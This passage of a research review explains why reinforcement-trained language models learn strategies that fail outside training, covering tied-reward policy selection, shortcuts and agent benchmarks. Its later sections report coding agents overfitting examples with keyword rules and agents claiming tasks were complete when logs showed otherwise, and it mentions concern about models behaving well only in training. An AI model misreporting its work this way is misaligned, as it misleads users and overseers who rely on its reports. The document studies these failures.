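For example, a model might have a 40% chance of solving a puzzle at the start, 70% after setting up the right equations, 60% after a clumsy step, and 100% after writing a correct answer. The advantages of these three steps are +0.3, −0.1 and +0.4. They add up to 0.6, which is the final reward minus the chance of success at the start.

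GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same score, so it doesn't measure these steps separately. But Pang and Wang prove that, averaged over many large groups of attempts, its updates point in nearly the same direction as if it measured each step. A token that makes no difference to the outcome appears in right and wrong attempts alike, so its positive and negative scores cancel out. With 16 attempts per puzzle, any single update is a noisy version of this average.

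### Does the credited strategy have to survive a shift?

The advantage identity holds for any strategy, whether the model derives the answer, guesses it or uses a shortcut. It measures the current model's progress on training problems. *Rewarding Progress* (2024), which studied rewards for individual reasoning steps, found that rewarding a model for its own progress in this way gives the same gradients as rewarding only the final outcome. The identity therefore describes ordinary training in more detail, but adds no preference for strategies that generalise.

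It also follows from the identity that every successful attempt at the same puzzle earns the same total advantage, whether the model derived the answer or guessed it. Derivation gains ground only if it succeeds more often in training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) has a similar theorem, which makes the necessary assumption explicit. If a fraction *q* of the model's attempts use correct reasoning, and correct and incorrect reasoning lead to right answers with probabilities α and β, the expected advantage of correct reasoning is

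$$\frac{(1-q)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The theorem assumes that α is greater than β. That is reasonable for correct and incorrect reasoning, but the formula applies equally well to derivation and enumeration, where it need not be true. Suppose a model uses each strategy half the time on short puzzles, and is right 30% of the time with derivation, which it does clumsily, and 60% with enumeration. Choosing derivation then lowers its chance of success from 45% to 30%, and training makes that choice less likely, even if derivation is the only strategy that could work on ten digits.

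Advantage is also only loosely related to information. Raising the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% supplies one bit of information, and so does raising it from 50% to 100%, but the advantages are 0.001 and 0.5 respectively. Early progress on a hard puzzle can therefore supply plenty of information but receive very little credit.

Mono is a counterexample to any stronger reading of the theory. The identity applied throughout its training, and by the end Mono used derivation in 85% of in-distribution attempts, but it still dropped derivation on harder puzzles. No training update depended on how it handled ten-digit puzzles.

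The theory can predict how changes to the training puzzles will affect the strategies a model learns. Pang and Wang tested this by cutting the token limit in training from about 8,000 to 5,000 and, in a separate run, adding restrictions to the puzzles, such as a list of values that the first digit couldn't take. Both changes make guessing less likely to succeed, and both led to more derivation on the shifted tests. But Mixed remained the most accurate overall, including on Length Change, so more derivation again did not guarantee more correct answers.

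They also tried the idea on Sokoban, the box-pushing game from the fourth section, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. With ordinary training, the success rate rose to 24% over 60 steps and then fell below 10% over the next 40. When they mixed in smaller boards that the model had to solve within two moves of the shortest solution, the success rate rose to about 30%. This shows that stricter tasks can steady training, but the test did not involve a shift, and they had no way to label strategies in Sokoban.

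### A modest transfer to mathematics

Finally, Pang and Wang tested Mono and Mixed on mathematics, with no further training. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Before training | Mixed | Mono |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 76.0 | 75.8 | 77.2 |
| Minerva-Math | 36.0 | 37.5 | 34.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 47.5 | 62.5 | 55.0 |
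| OlympiadBench | 37.6 | 39.9 | 38.1 |
| Average | 35.1 | 39.8 | 35.9 |

Mixed gained almost 5 points on average, but about 4.2 of those points come from nine more correct answers on three small tests. Compared with the original model, it solved one more problem on AIME 2024 (30 problems), two more on AIME 2025 (30 problems) and six more on AMC 2023 (40 problems). *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on such small tests can vary by 5 to 15 points with the random seed alone, and recommends averaging at least ten runs. Pang and Wang used one deterministic answer per problem, which removes the randomness of sampling but not the uncertainty of a small test. On the larger benchmarks, the changes were between −0.2 and +2.3 points.

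Qwen2.5 models may also have been trained on some mathematics test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives this as the main reason for Qwen2.5-Math-7B's unusual gains on MATH-500. The model used here is a different but related one, and Mixed did not gain on MATH-500 anyway. Answer format could also cause false gains. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared four pairs of models and traced 82% of the improvement on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics to answers moving to where the scoring program looks for them. Lyu found almost no such effect for written mathematics answers when the program read the boxed answer, so format is a less likely explanation for the gains here.

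The models' written solutions suggest what may have transferred. One AIME 2025 problem asks for the sum of the bases *b* above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. Mixed rewrote 9*b* + 7 as 9(*b* + 7) − 56, so *b* + 7 had to divide 56. It checked every divisor and found 21 and 49, which gave the correct answer, 70. Mono checked only the divisors of 7 and found only 49. But on a MATH-500 problem that required long division of polynomials, Mono completed all the steps, while Mixed lost track and answered 0. Pang and Wang conclude that Mixed is better at keeping to the structure of a problem and Mono at long calculations. They chose these examples from problems where the two models disagreed, and they don't report how often each pattern occurred.

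## Why does training favour strategies that fail elsewhere?

Mono's training never rewarded it for working backward on ten-digit puzzles. This explains how strategy collapse was possible, but not why the model learned a habit that failed instead of one that would have kept working. Researchers have proposed three general explanations for such failures. A model trained on many tasks may treat every new task as one of them. Two behaviours that differ only on problems outside the training set receive the same reward during training. Models may also tend to learn simple rules, including some that work only on the training problems. The evidence for all three explanations comes mostly from small models and artificial tasks.

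### A model that expects its training tasks

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) argues that a network trained on many tasks comes to behave like a Bayesian reasoner. Such a reasoner starts with a prior, a probability for each possible task, and revises it as observations come in.

Suppose each training sequence comes from one of two coins, picked at random. One coin is fair and the other lands heads 90% of the time. The network sees the tosses but not the coin, and has to predict the next toss. The biased coin produces two heads in a row 81% of the time and the fair coin 25%, so 76% of the training sequences that begin with two heads come from the biased coin. In those sequences as a whole, the next toss is heads 81% of the time. A network that learns this frequency gives the same answer as Bayes' rule without ever computing the rule. In general,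 the best prediction of the next observation *x<sub>t</sub>* is

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})$$

where θ is a task and *x*<sub><*t*</sub> stands for the observations so far. Before any observations, *P*(θ) is simply the share of task θ in the training set, so whoever assembles the training tasks also sets the prior. Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to agents that act for reward, where the ideal agent earns the most on average over the training tasks.

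The argument comes with a guarantee. If the true task is θ\*, the prediction loss after *t* observations exceeds that of a predictor that knew the task from the start by an average of at most

$$\frac{-\log P(\theta^*)}{t}$$

per observation. For a task that makes up 1% of training, the total excess is at most 6.6 bits, however long the sequence. For a task that makes up one part in a million, it is about 20 bits. For a task with no share at all, the limit is infinite, which means there is no guarantee. Ortega and colleagues assume throughout that the true task is among those in training.

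That assumption fails if the tosses come from a third coin, which lands heads only 10% of the time. The tosses soon rule out the coin that favours heads, so a network that follows the theory settles on the fair coin and predicts that half the tosses will land heads. More tosses only increase the probability it assigns to the fair coin.

The error is milder when the prior gives unfamiliar tasks a little weight. In the first section's insect example, from Binz and colleagues, the training species average 10 cm in length, with a variance of 9 between species and 4 within each species. The best estimate of a new species' average length is a weighted average of 10 cm and the mean of the *n* specimens seen so far, with a weight of 4/(4 + 9*n*) on the 10 cm. With three specimens, that weight is 13%. For species like those in training, the weighted estimate has an average squared error 13% lower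 than the specimens' mean. For a species that averages 25 cm, it is typically about 1.9 cm too low, and its average squared error is 3.6 times that of the specimens' mean. After 30 specimens, it is only about 0.2 cm too low, but an agent that gets three attempts at a task may never collect enough evidence to overcome its prior.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this theory on real networks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using prediction tasks and bandit problems. The trained agents behaved much like ideal Bayesian ones and had a similar computational structure. However, Binz and colleagues know of no theorem that guarantees training will find the Bayesian solution, and they cite a case in which it didn't. Ortega and colleagues add that a network's accuracy in situations that never arose in training, such as longer sequences, depends on how it happens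 to generalise. The theory is therefore least informative about the kind of shift that Mono failed on.

### How many training tasks are enough?

The Bayesian account predicts that a model trained on only a few tasks handles those tasks perfectly and gets all others wrong. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested this by varying the number of training tasks. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. A small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) received up to 16 inputs, each with a noisy sum of its values weighted by the hidden numbers, and had to predict the sum for each new input.

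There are two ideal ways to do this. A Bayesian who knows the training lists compares the examples with each list and averages the lists that fit. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, estimates the eight numbers from the examples, so it works for any list. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the Bayesian, nearly perfect on the training tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression.

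The researchers also found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More examples of each task pushed the transformer toward the specialist's method below the threshold but toward ridge regression above it, where its performance on new tasks became nearly optimal. The threshold was higher for larger networks and lower with stronger weight decay, which penalises large parameters during training.

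These results fit the Bayesian account below the threshold but contradict its strict form above it. Above the threshold, the specialist's method would still have given the lowest training error, and the transformer did well on new tasks only because it did not quite reach that minimum. The experiment shows that a network can learn a general method from a finite number of tasks, but not that the method works under a distribution shift, because the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks.

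Pang and Wang's later puzzle experiments, described in the previous section, suggest that the kind of task matters as well as the number. Adding functions with one solution prevented strategy collapse, but adding more functions with many solutions did not. Because Pang and Wang used far fewer tasks than Raventós and colleagues, their results don't show whether a similar threshold exists for language models trained by reinforcement learning.

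### Policies that earn the same reward

Reinforcement learning scores a policy only on the training problems. If two policies behave identically there, their rewards are identical too, however much they differ elsewhere. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simple model of this situation. They treat a language model as a weighted mixture of fixed policies:

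$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = w_1\,\pi_1(y \mid x) + \dots + w_N\,\pi_N(y \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, and *w<sub>i</sub>* the share of responses that come from policy *i*. Training adjusts only one number for each policy, η<sub>i</sub>, and the shares are proportional to exp(η<sub>i</sub>). If *r<sub>i</sub>* is the average reward of policy *i* on the training problems and *R̄* is the average for the whole mixture, then gradient ascent changes η<sub>i</sub> at the rate

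$$\dot\eta_i = w_i\,(r_i - \bar R)$$

This equation does not include behaviour outside the training set. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the share of any policy that earns less than the highest reward shrinks to zero. Among policies that tie for the highest reward, those that start with a larger share increase their lead over the others.

An invented example with the digit puzzles shows how much this can matter. Policy A works backward on every puzzle, policy B works backward on short puzzles and guesses on long ones, and policy C always guesses. The training puzzles are all short. Following the equation from the starting shares gives:

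| Policy | Training reward | Share at the start | Share midway | Share late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always works backward | 0.9 | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| B: works backward on short puzzles only | 0.9 | 40% | 74% | 96% |
| C: always guesses | 0.5 | 40% | 7% | 0.1% |

Policy A nearly disappears, even though no policy beats it in training, because B was more common at the start. This outcome depends on the update rule. Under a variant called natural gradient ascent, A and B would keep their original ratio of one to two. Training a real language model also changes the policies themselves, not only their shares.

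Barzdukas and colleagues tested whether a language model could behave like such a mixture. They took 375 multiple-choice school science questions from the ARC-Easy dataset and made two copies of each, one starting with the label "Distribution: A" and the other with "Distribution: B". For every copy, they wrote one answer from each of two characters, beginning with the character's name. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the opposite. After supervised fine-tuning on all 1,500 combinations, Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob otherwise, whatever the label.

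The next stage used reinforcement learning with GRPO on questions with label A, rewarding only correct answers. The model learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A but fell from 40% to zero under label B, even though the questions were of exactly the same kind. Training under label B instead produced the opposite pattern. The original Gemma model scored 65% before either stage, so reinforcement learning mostly restored an existing ability under one label and stopped the model from using it under the other.

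The researchers repeated the experiment with other models and with less artificial cues. The table gives accuracy before and after reinforcement learning, in percent.

| Version | On the trained kind of question | On the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40 → 63 | 40 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38 → 79 | 39 → 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31 → 65 | 35 → 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46 → 92 | 44 → 0 |
| Characters give a wrong answer instead of refusing | 40 → 65 | 40 → 15 |
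| No labels; science questions against reading comprehension | 17 → 34 | 37 → 0 |
| No names; one policy reasons in English, the other in Chinese | 38 → 87 | 55 → 11 |

In the last version, reinforcement learning under label B never directly rewarded reasoning in any particular language. Even so, the model went from reasoning in Chinese on 40% of label A questions to 95%, because reasoning in Chinese had led to right answers under label B.

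Training under label A did harm under label B because the model had learned from the fine-tuning mixture to pick a name regardless of the label. When training made it favour "Alice" under label A, it also favoured "Alice" under label B. A model whose choice already depended on the label might have kept answering as Bob half the time under label B. The modular arithmetic model in the third section did learn to match its strategy to the type of problem, but its training included both types.

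### Gaps in coverage and in time

Barzdukas and colleagues used the same method to illustrate two problems a developer might face. The first is a training set that covers only some of the tasks the model will be given in use. They built a mixture of 20 policies for six labels. Each policy answered correctly under a different set of three labels and refused under the other three. Reinforcement learning on labels A, D and F selected the one policy that answered under all three. Accuracy rose to about 60% on those labels and fell to zero on the others. The mixture contained no policy that answered under all six labels. Such a policy would have earned the same reward in training as the selected one, so which of them training favoured would have depended on something else, such as how common each was at the start.

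The other problem is that tasks change over time. One proposed remedy is to keep retraining the model on recent tasks. In this experiment, questions were labelled by year from 2024 to 2027, and three policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. The policy that stopped at 2024 started with a share of 78%. After training on 2025 questions, the policy that stopped at 2025 had 81%, and after training on 2026 questions, the one that stopped at 2026 had 96%. Each round improved accuracy on the year it covered, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero.

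The first of these rounds also fits the prediction about ties. The 2025 and 2026 policies both answer 2025 questions correctly, so they earn the same reward. The fine-tuning data contained three times as many examples of the 2025 policy as of the 2026 policy, and after the round the model used the 2025 policy at least four times as often.

The researchers ran these experiments partly because they worried that a model might deliberately behave well on anything that looks like training and pursue other aims elsewhere, but nothing in the experiments requires a model to plan or intend anything. They also built in every failure. All three policies for years, for example, refused questions about 2027 from the start, so no amount of reward on earlier years could have selected one that answered them. The experiments show that success in training can come with total failure elsewhere, but not how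 often this happens when nobody builds the failure in. Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that their set-ups are small and synthetic, and that it was hard to make them realistic in several respects at once.

### Simple rules and irrelevant text

When several rules fit the training data equally well, a learner's preferences determine which one it picks. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the developers of MAGE) studies an idealised learner that prefers simple rules. Of the rules consistent with its training examples, the learner always picks the one with the shortest description length, which is the number of bits needed to write the rule down.

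On new problems from the same source, this preference works well. A standard theorem limits the error of a rule *f* that fits *n* random examples to at most

$$\frac{|f|\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability 1 − δ, where |*f*| is the rule's length in bits. A 1,000-bit rule that fits 10,000 examples therefore has an error rate of at most 7%, with 95% confidence. The theorem applies just as well to a shortcut as to the intended rule, but it offers no protection when the source changes. Suppose the task is to accept strings made of some zeros followed by the same number of ones, and the training set contains every string of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists those two strings can be shorter than one that compares the counts, and it wrongly rejects 000111.

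In a chain of thought, a model can learn shortcuts from text that is irrelevant to the current step. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1) with arithmetic modulo 10, a model doubles 2 to get 4, squares that to get 6, and adds 1 to get 7. An ordinary chain of thought keeps all these steps in one text. A recursive model runs the same network in a separate context for each subproblem and returns only the answer, so each context leaves out the work done on other subproblems. Suppose that in every training example, a number from deep inside the calculation happens to equal the final answer. A model with the whole text in its context can learn to copy that number, but a recursive model can't, because the number isn't in its context when it writes the final answer.

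Yang and colleagues prove that if a model answers every training step correctly and its answers depend only on the text of the current subproblem (the visible context), it will also be right whenever the same visible context appears in a different, longer or deeper problem. Their second result concerns a model that reads all the text. If it learns a rule that fits the training data and is shorter than any fitting rule limited to the visible context, its answer to at least one training subproblem will change when that subproblem appears alone. If no answers changed, the same rule could run on the visible contexts alone and still fit the data, which contradicts its being shorter than every fitting rule limited to them.

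These results assume that training finds the shortest rule, which real training doesn't reliably do. They also assume that the right answer to each step depends only on the visible context, but an agent may need an error message or a user's instruction from much earlier. The guarantee covers only subproblems that appeared in training. The theorem shows what follows if a dataset contains a shorter shortcut, but not that any given dataset contains one.

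### Testing the shortcut explanation

The researchers trained six-layer transformers to evaluate expressions like the one above, using worked examples that showed how to split each problem. One version saw the full text and the other saw one subproblem at a time. With enough examples, both became nearly perfect on new expressions from the same source. They then limited training to calculations of up to 595 tokens and tested longer ones (accuracy in percent):

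| Length relative to the training limit | One subproblem at a time | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 99.6 to 100 | 99.6 to 100 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6 | 14.2 |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4 | 10.1 |
| Over 5 | 76.4 | 9.7 |

Guessing among ten digits would score about 10%, so the full-text version loses almost all its ability by twice the training length. The recursive version's score drops in the last row, where some subproblems are longer than any in training.

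This doesn't prove that the full-text version had learned a shortcut, because it also had to read texts longer than any it had seen, which could cause trouble by itself. The recursive version mostly read short texts. Yang and colleagues recognise that the length test can't identify the rule a network has learned, so they also planted shortcuts in six sets of training problems. In each set, some feature of the full text always matched the answer during training but not in the test, such as a number returned by an inner step or whether the answer fell at an odd or even position.

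The full-text version scored between 0.3% and 14.7% on these tests, and between 70% and 99% of its answers matched the shortcut's. The recursive version scored 86% or more on all six. In one set, the shortcut helped in distribution, where the full-text version scored 99.7% and the recursive version 90.3%, so a developer who looked only at in-distribution scores would have wrongly chosen the full-text version.

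These experiments are good evidence that the networks use shortcuts when they are available, but the researchers supplied the shortcuts and made sure the recursive version had no access to them. Isolating a subproblem would not remove a shortcut inside it. The networks also learned from worked examples instead of rewards, and those examples taught them how to divide each problem, so neither version had to choose a strategy.

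### Telling the explanations apart

The tied-rewards argument shows that training can leave the choice between two policies open. One of the other two explanations is that the mix of training tasks settles the choice, and the other is that the length of the competing rules does. More than one explanation can be true of the same model, but they make different predictions.

Only the Bayesian account predicts that a model will correct itself gradually as evidence builds within a task, provided training included at least a few tasks of that kind. Researchers could test this with the agents in the fifth section whose tools began to work in reverse. Suppose one training question in a hundred had used reversed tools. On the Bayesian account, the agent would start by assuming normal tools and switch after a few surprising results, and it would switch sooner if reversed tools had been more common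 in training. A model that had settled on one policy for the whole task would not switch.

If reinforcement learning mainly selects among existing policies, failures should depend on what the model could do before training. Two models with the same training problems and the same final reward could fail in different places because they started with different mixtures of policies. The model should also retain abilities it has stopped using. Barzdukas and colleagues began the fine-tuned model's answers with "I am Alice" or "I am Bob" to check that it had learned both characters. Repeating this check after reinforcement learning under label A would show whether Bob could still answer under label B. In Zhou and Li's Countdown experiment, supplying an unusual opening led the model to solutions it had almost stopped finding, which suggests that unused abilities can remain.

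If a preference for simple rules causes these failures, changing irrelevant text should change the answer, the wrong answers should match those a particular shortcut would produce, and hiding the irrelevant text should help even if the training problems stay the same. Neither of the other explanations predicts all three results. One agent in the fifth section lost 30 points when irrelevant text surrounded its questions, which fits this explanation, but the agent may just have had trouble finding the questions.

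Simplicity might also explain the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. A rule that stores every training task gets longer with each new one, while a general method like ridge regression stays the same length, so beyond some number of tasks the general method is shorter. This would also explain why weight decay lowers the threshold, if smaller parameters amount to a simpler rule. Raventós and colleagues didn't measure description lengths, so this remains a conjecture. If it is right, a preference for simple rules leads to shortcuts on narrow training sets and general methods on broad ones.

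No single explanation fits Mono neatly. Simplicity alone would seem to favour enumeration, since one short procedure works for every function, but Mono mostly worked backward in training, where that earned more reward. Tied rewards explain why a policy of working backward only on short puzzles could survive, but not why it beat the alternative. If Mono could finish long puzzles when given the first line of a derivation, that would favour policy selection. If it instead started deriving by itself after seeing a few solved long puzzles in its prompt, the Bayesian account would be more natural.

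## What do these failures look like in current agents, and when do they do harm?

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning benchmarks, has examined how large commercial models fail when researchers have not deliberately caused the failure. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark has 135 small games that come without instructions, so the player must work out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) reviews 160 recorded runs by a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, along with the reasoning the models wrote as they played.

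### Unknown games taken for known ones

The models repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for well-known ones such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Breakout and Pong. In its notes on a game about key combinations, GPT-5.5 compared the game to Breakout, "with bricks at the top and a paddle" (quoted in The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*). Once a model settled on a resemblance like this, it spent its moves testing rules the game didn't have.

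The most common failure was to identify what an action did but not how it could help complete the task. In a game about copying a picture with paint, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth step that one action turned a bucket, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never combined the two by turning the bucket the right way and then dipping it.

Winning a level could also entrench a mistake. In another game, Opus cleared the first level in 37 actions on the theory that a click teleports its character. The real rules involve matching shapes and pushing, but the first level was forgiving enough for the wrong theory to work. On the second level, Opus kept clicking targets and never recovered. A reward based only on the result would have reinforced everything Opus did on the first level.

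The two models tended to make opposite mistakes. Opus settled early on one theory and kept to it, whether or not it was right. GPT-5.5 considered more theories and was more likely to name the right one, but often failed to act on that theory. In a game built on mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect, then moved on to theories based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

The Bayesian account in the previous section would predict mistakes like taking a new game for Breakout, since on that account a model treats every new task as one of its training tasks. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so outsiders can only infer that these games weren't in it. When a model compares a game to a familiar one in its written reasoning, the comparison may also have little to do with its next move. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the standard runs, so ARC Prize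 used separate runs that encouraged the model to describe how it interpreted the game, which may have invited comparisons. Coding agents searched the runs for failures and people then checked the findings by hand, but ARC Prize gives no count for any of these patterns.

### From under 1% to 62.7%

Scores have risen quickly since then. The table's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 come from two articles in The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

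| Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Official | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | Official | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own run, with two extra settings | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

These percentages measure how efficiently a model clears levels compared with a human, not the share of games it wins. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score on each level is the human's number of actions divided by the model's, squared, with a maximum of 1. The human is the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that clears a level with twice as many actions as the human scores 25% on it, and one that takes five times as many scores 4%. A model can therefore clear a few levels and still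 have a very low score.

The set-up affects the scores almost as much as the model does. The official test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. According to OpenAI, it also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages, the score was about five times as high. If the test also discarded GPT-5.5's reasoning after every action, some of that model's drifting between theories may have been due to losing its earlier reasoning.

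ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports a similar effect. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves its reasoning between requests. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. On the Provider Adapter harness, it scored at least 98.4% at every setting from medium up. Astra can evidently work out nearly all the games, so its lower scores on the Standard harness probably came mostly from losing track of what it had already learned.

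It is harder to say whether models still mistake new games for familiar ones. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, invented a shorthand for tracking them, and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. These results would be unlikely if Astra often made mistakes like the Breakout one, but it may still have made them in its failed runs. Reading its failed Standard runs the way the foundation read the 160 earlier runs would check this directly.

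### Failures that anyone can see

How much harm a failure does depends largely on whether anyone notices it. Some failures are a visible loss of skill, where the agent produces clearly bad results. Others go unnoticed because the wrong result looks right. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent stays skilled but pursues a different goal from the one its training was meant to teach.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores show a loss of skill that is easy to see and does no harm beyond wasted game moves. A test with Duke University, described in The Decoder's article on the benchmark's launch, shows the same. Opus 4.6 ran inside a harness that people had written by hand, and scored 97.1% on a game they knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness's strategies came from people rather than from training, but they still failed to transfer.

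In an older example, *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. Beyond a certain size accuracy fell to zero, and near that size the models wrote less reasoning even though they had room for more. Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the study had confused limits on output with limits on reasoning. A tower of 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, which is too many to write out, but models that failed to list the moves for a tall tower could still write a short program to generate them. Some of the study's river-crossing puzzles also had no solution. The models are now several generations old, but experiments that limit the length of an attempt, such as Pang and Wang's, can still make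 a limit on output look like a limit on reasoning.

### Passing the examples and missing the requirement

Failures are harder to notice when the person relying on an agent sees only a few examples of its work. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking coding agents to build other agents. In ten tasks, the coding agent, or builder, receives a written requirement, such as one for an agent that translates scientific PDFs, and two example cases on which it can test its work as often as its budget allows. The researchers then freeze the new agent and run it on six unseen cases, which cover parts of the requirement that the examples leave out. Ten other tasks ask for new features in an existing agent, and five ask the builder to raise an agent's score on a known benchmark. The main comparison used five models as builders, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

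Of the 50 attempts to build an agent from scratch, 11 ended with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the examples. Those 11 agents averaged 9.9 on unseen cases, compared with 11.2 for all 50, so a near-perfect score on the examples did not indicate a better agent.

Part of this drop comes from the test's design, since an agent that does only half of what the requirement asks may still pass both examples. The five benchmark tasks are a cleaner test because their examples and unseen cases come from the same pool. On these tasks, the builders' changes raised scores by 13.1 points on the examples and 1.8 on unseen cases. Some of that gap would arise by chance, because the procedure keeps whichever version did best on the examples. But the builders' code also overfits in places. On the PinchBench benchmark, two DeepSeek builders wrote rules that looked for keywords in a request and picked ready-made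 instructions for the categories of task in the examples. Their scores rose by 8.1 and 59.4 points on the examples and fell by about 15 points each on unseen cases. These rules are shortcuts as the first section defines them, but they are in a program the builder wrote rather than in a network's weights.

Many of the failures were obvious. In 157 of 270 recorded runs on unseen cases, a newly built agent produced no valid result, nearly always because it crashed or ran out of time. Reviewing the code beforehand would have given little warning. A model that reviewed the source code gave an average score of 44.2 to the agents that later scored zero and 45.8 to the others. These averages exclude agents built by Qwen3.6, which did worst on both measures.

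Other failures would be easy to miss. One builder extended a documentation agent that had to produce five categories of output. The extended agent passed every validity check and reported its run as complete, but it left four of the five categories empty on all the unseen cases. Of the 33 agents that builders delivered in the tasks that added features, 13 reported outcomes that their own logs or stored data contradicted. The builders' own final reports were more reliable, though 6 of the 42 reports on newly built agents claimed the work was complete when the record contradicted this. Wang and colleagues found no such contradiction in any report that admitted partial failure.

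Scores for individual builders may be unreliable. The main comparison used one attempt per task, but when GPT-5.6 Sol attempted one of the feature tasks three times, it scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. GPT-5.6 Sol also drafted the tasks and judged the newly built agents, which could have favored it, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro still ranked above it. The gap between scores on examples and unseen cases looks more dependable. When the researchers had all ten agents rebuilt with 2.5 times as long to run each case, the agents averaged 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on unseen cases.

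### Success reported after a tool has changed

An agent can also create its own narrow set of examples by remembering what worked before. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Experience Rot*, using 12,624 runs with six models and small versions of a calendar, a task list and a mail program. An agent first completes a task, such as scheduling a meeting. The researchers then change one detail of the service without announcing it and set a similar task. In one case, they rename the participants field from "attendees" to "guests". If the agent uses the old name, the service accepts the request but ignores that field, and saves a meeting with no participants.

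The table gives the share of final tasks that agents completed correctly. Documentation counts as incomplete if it gives a number's range but not its meaning. For example, it might state that priority runs from 1 to 4 but not whether 1 or 4 is the most urgent.

| Documentation | No earlier task | Earlier task, no change since | Earlier task, then a silent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
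| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |

After a silent change, experienced agents therefore did much worse than agents new to the service. In 347 of 348 failures with complete documentation, the agent told the user that it had done the task. Often the agent had already been given the correct information. The 49% figure is for cases where the tool's definition, which the agent receives with every request, already listed the new field or values.

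Experience with a service stopped agents from checking its documentation. When only the documentation named the fields, agents new to a service searched it in every run before writing anything, while experienced agents searched it in at most 6% of runs, whether or not the service had changed. One model noticed that a field had disappeared from the definition and used it anyway, writing, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." The agents in the fifth section that kept using reversed tools in the old order learned that habit over long training, but here a single earlier task in the context was enough. The habit grew stronger with repetition, and success after a change fell from 46% with one earlier task to 33% with three and 26% with ten.

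The agents could still do the task. In 97 runs, an agent made the outdated request and then checked what the service had stored, and in 94 of them it found and corrected the error. When the documentation was complete, telling agents to check raised success from 46% to 91% but more than doubled the number of model calls. Telling them that the service had been updated raised success only to 50%.

Researchers can easily miss this failure if they write the agent's history themselves. When Xu and colleagues supplied an earlier task that ended with a check of the result, the agents copied the check along with the request, and 88% succeeded after a change.

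When documentation is incomplete, memory still helps on average as long as fewer than about 48% of tasks follow a silent change. Experienced agents succeed on average in (100 − 77*q*)% of tasks, where *q* is the share that follow a silent change, compared with 63% for agents without experience. If one task in twenty follows a change, experienced agents succeed 96% of the time, but they will usually tell users that the other 4% succeeded too.

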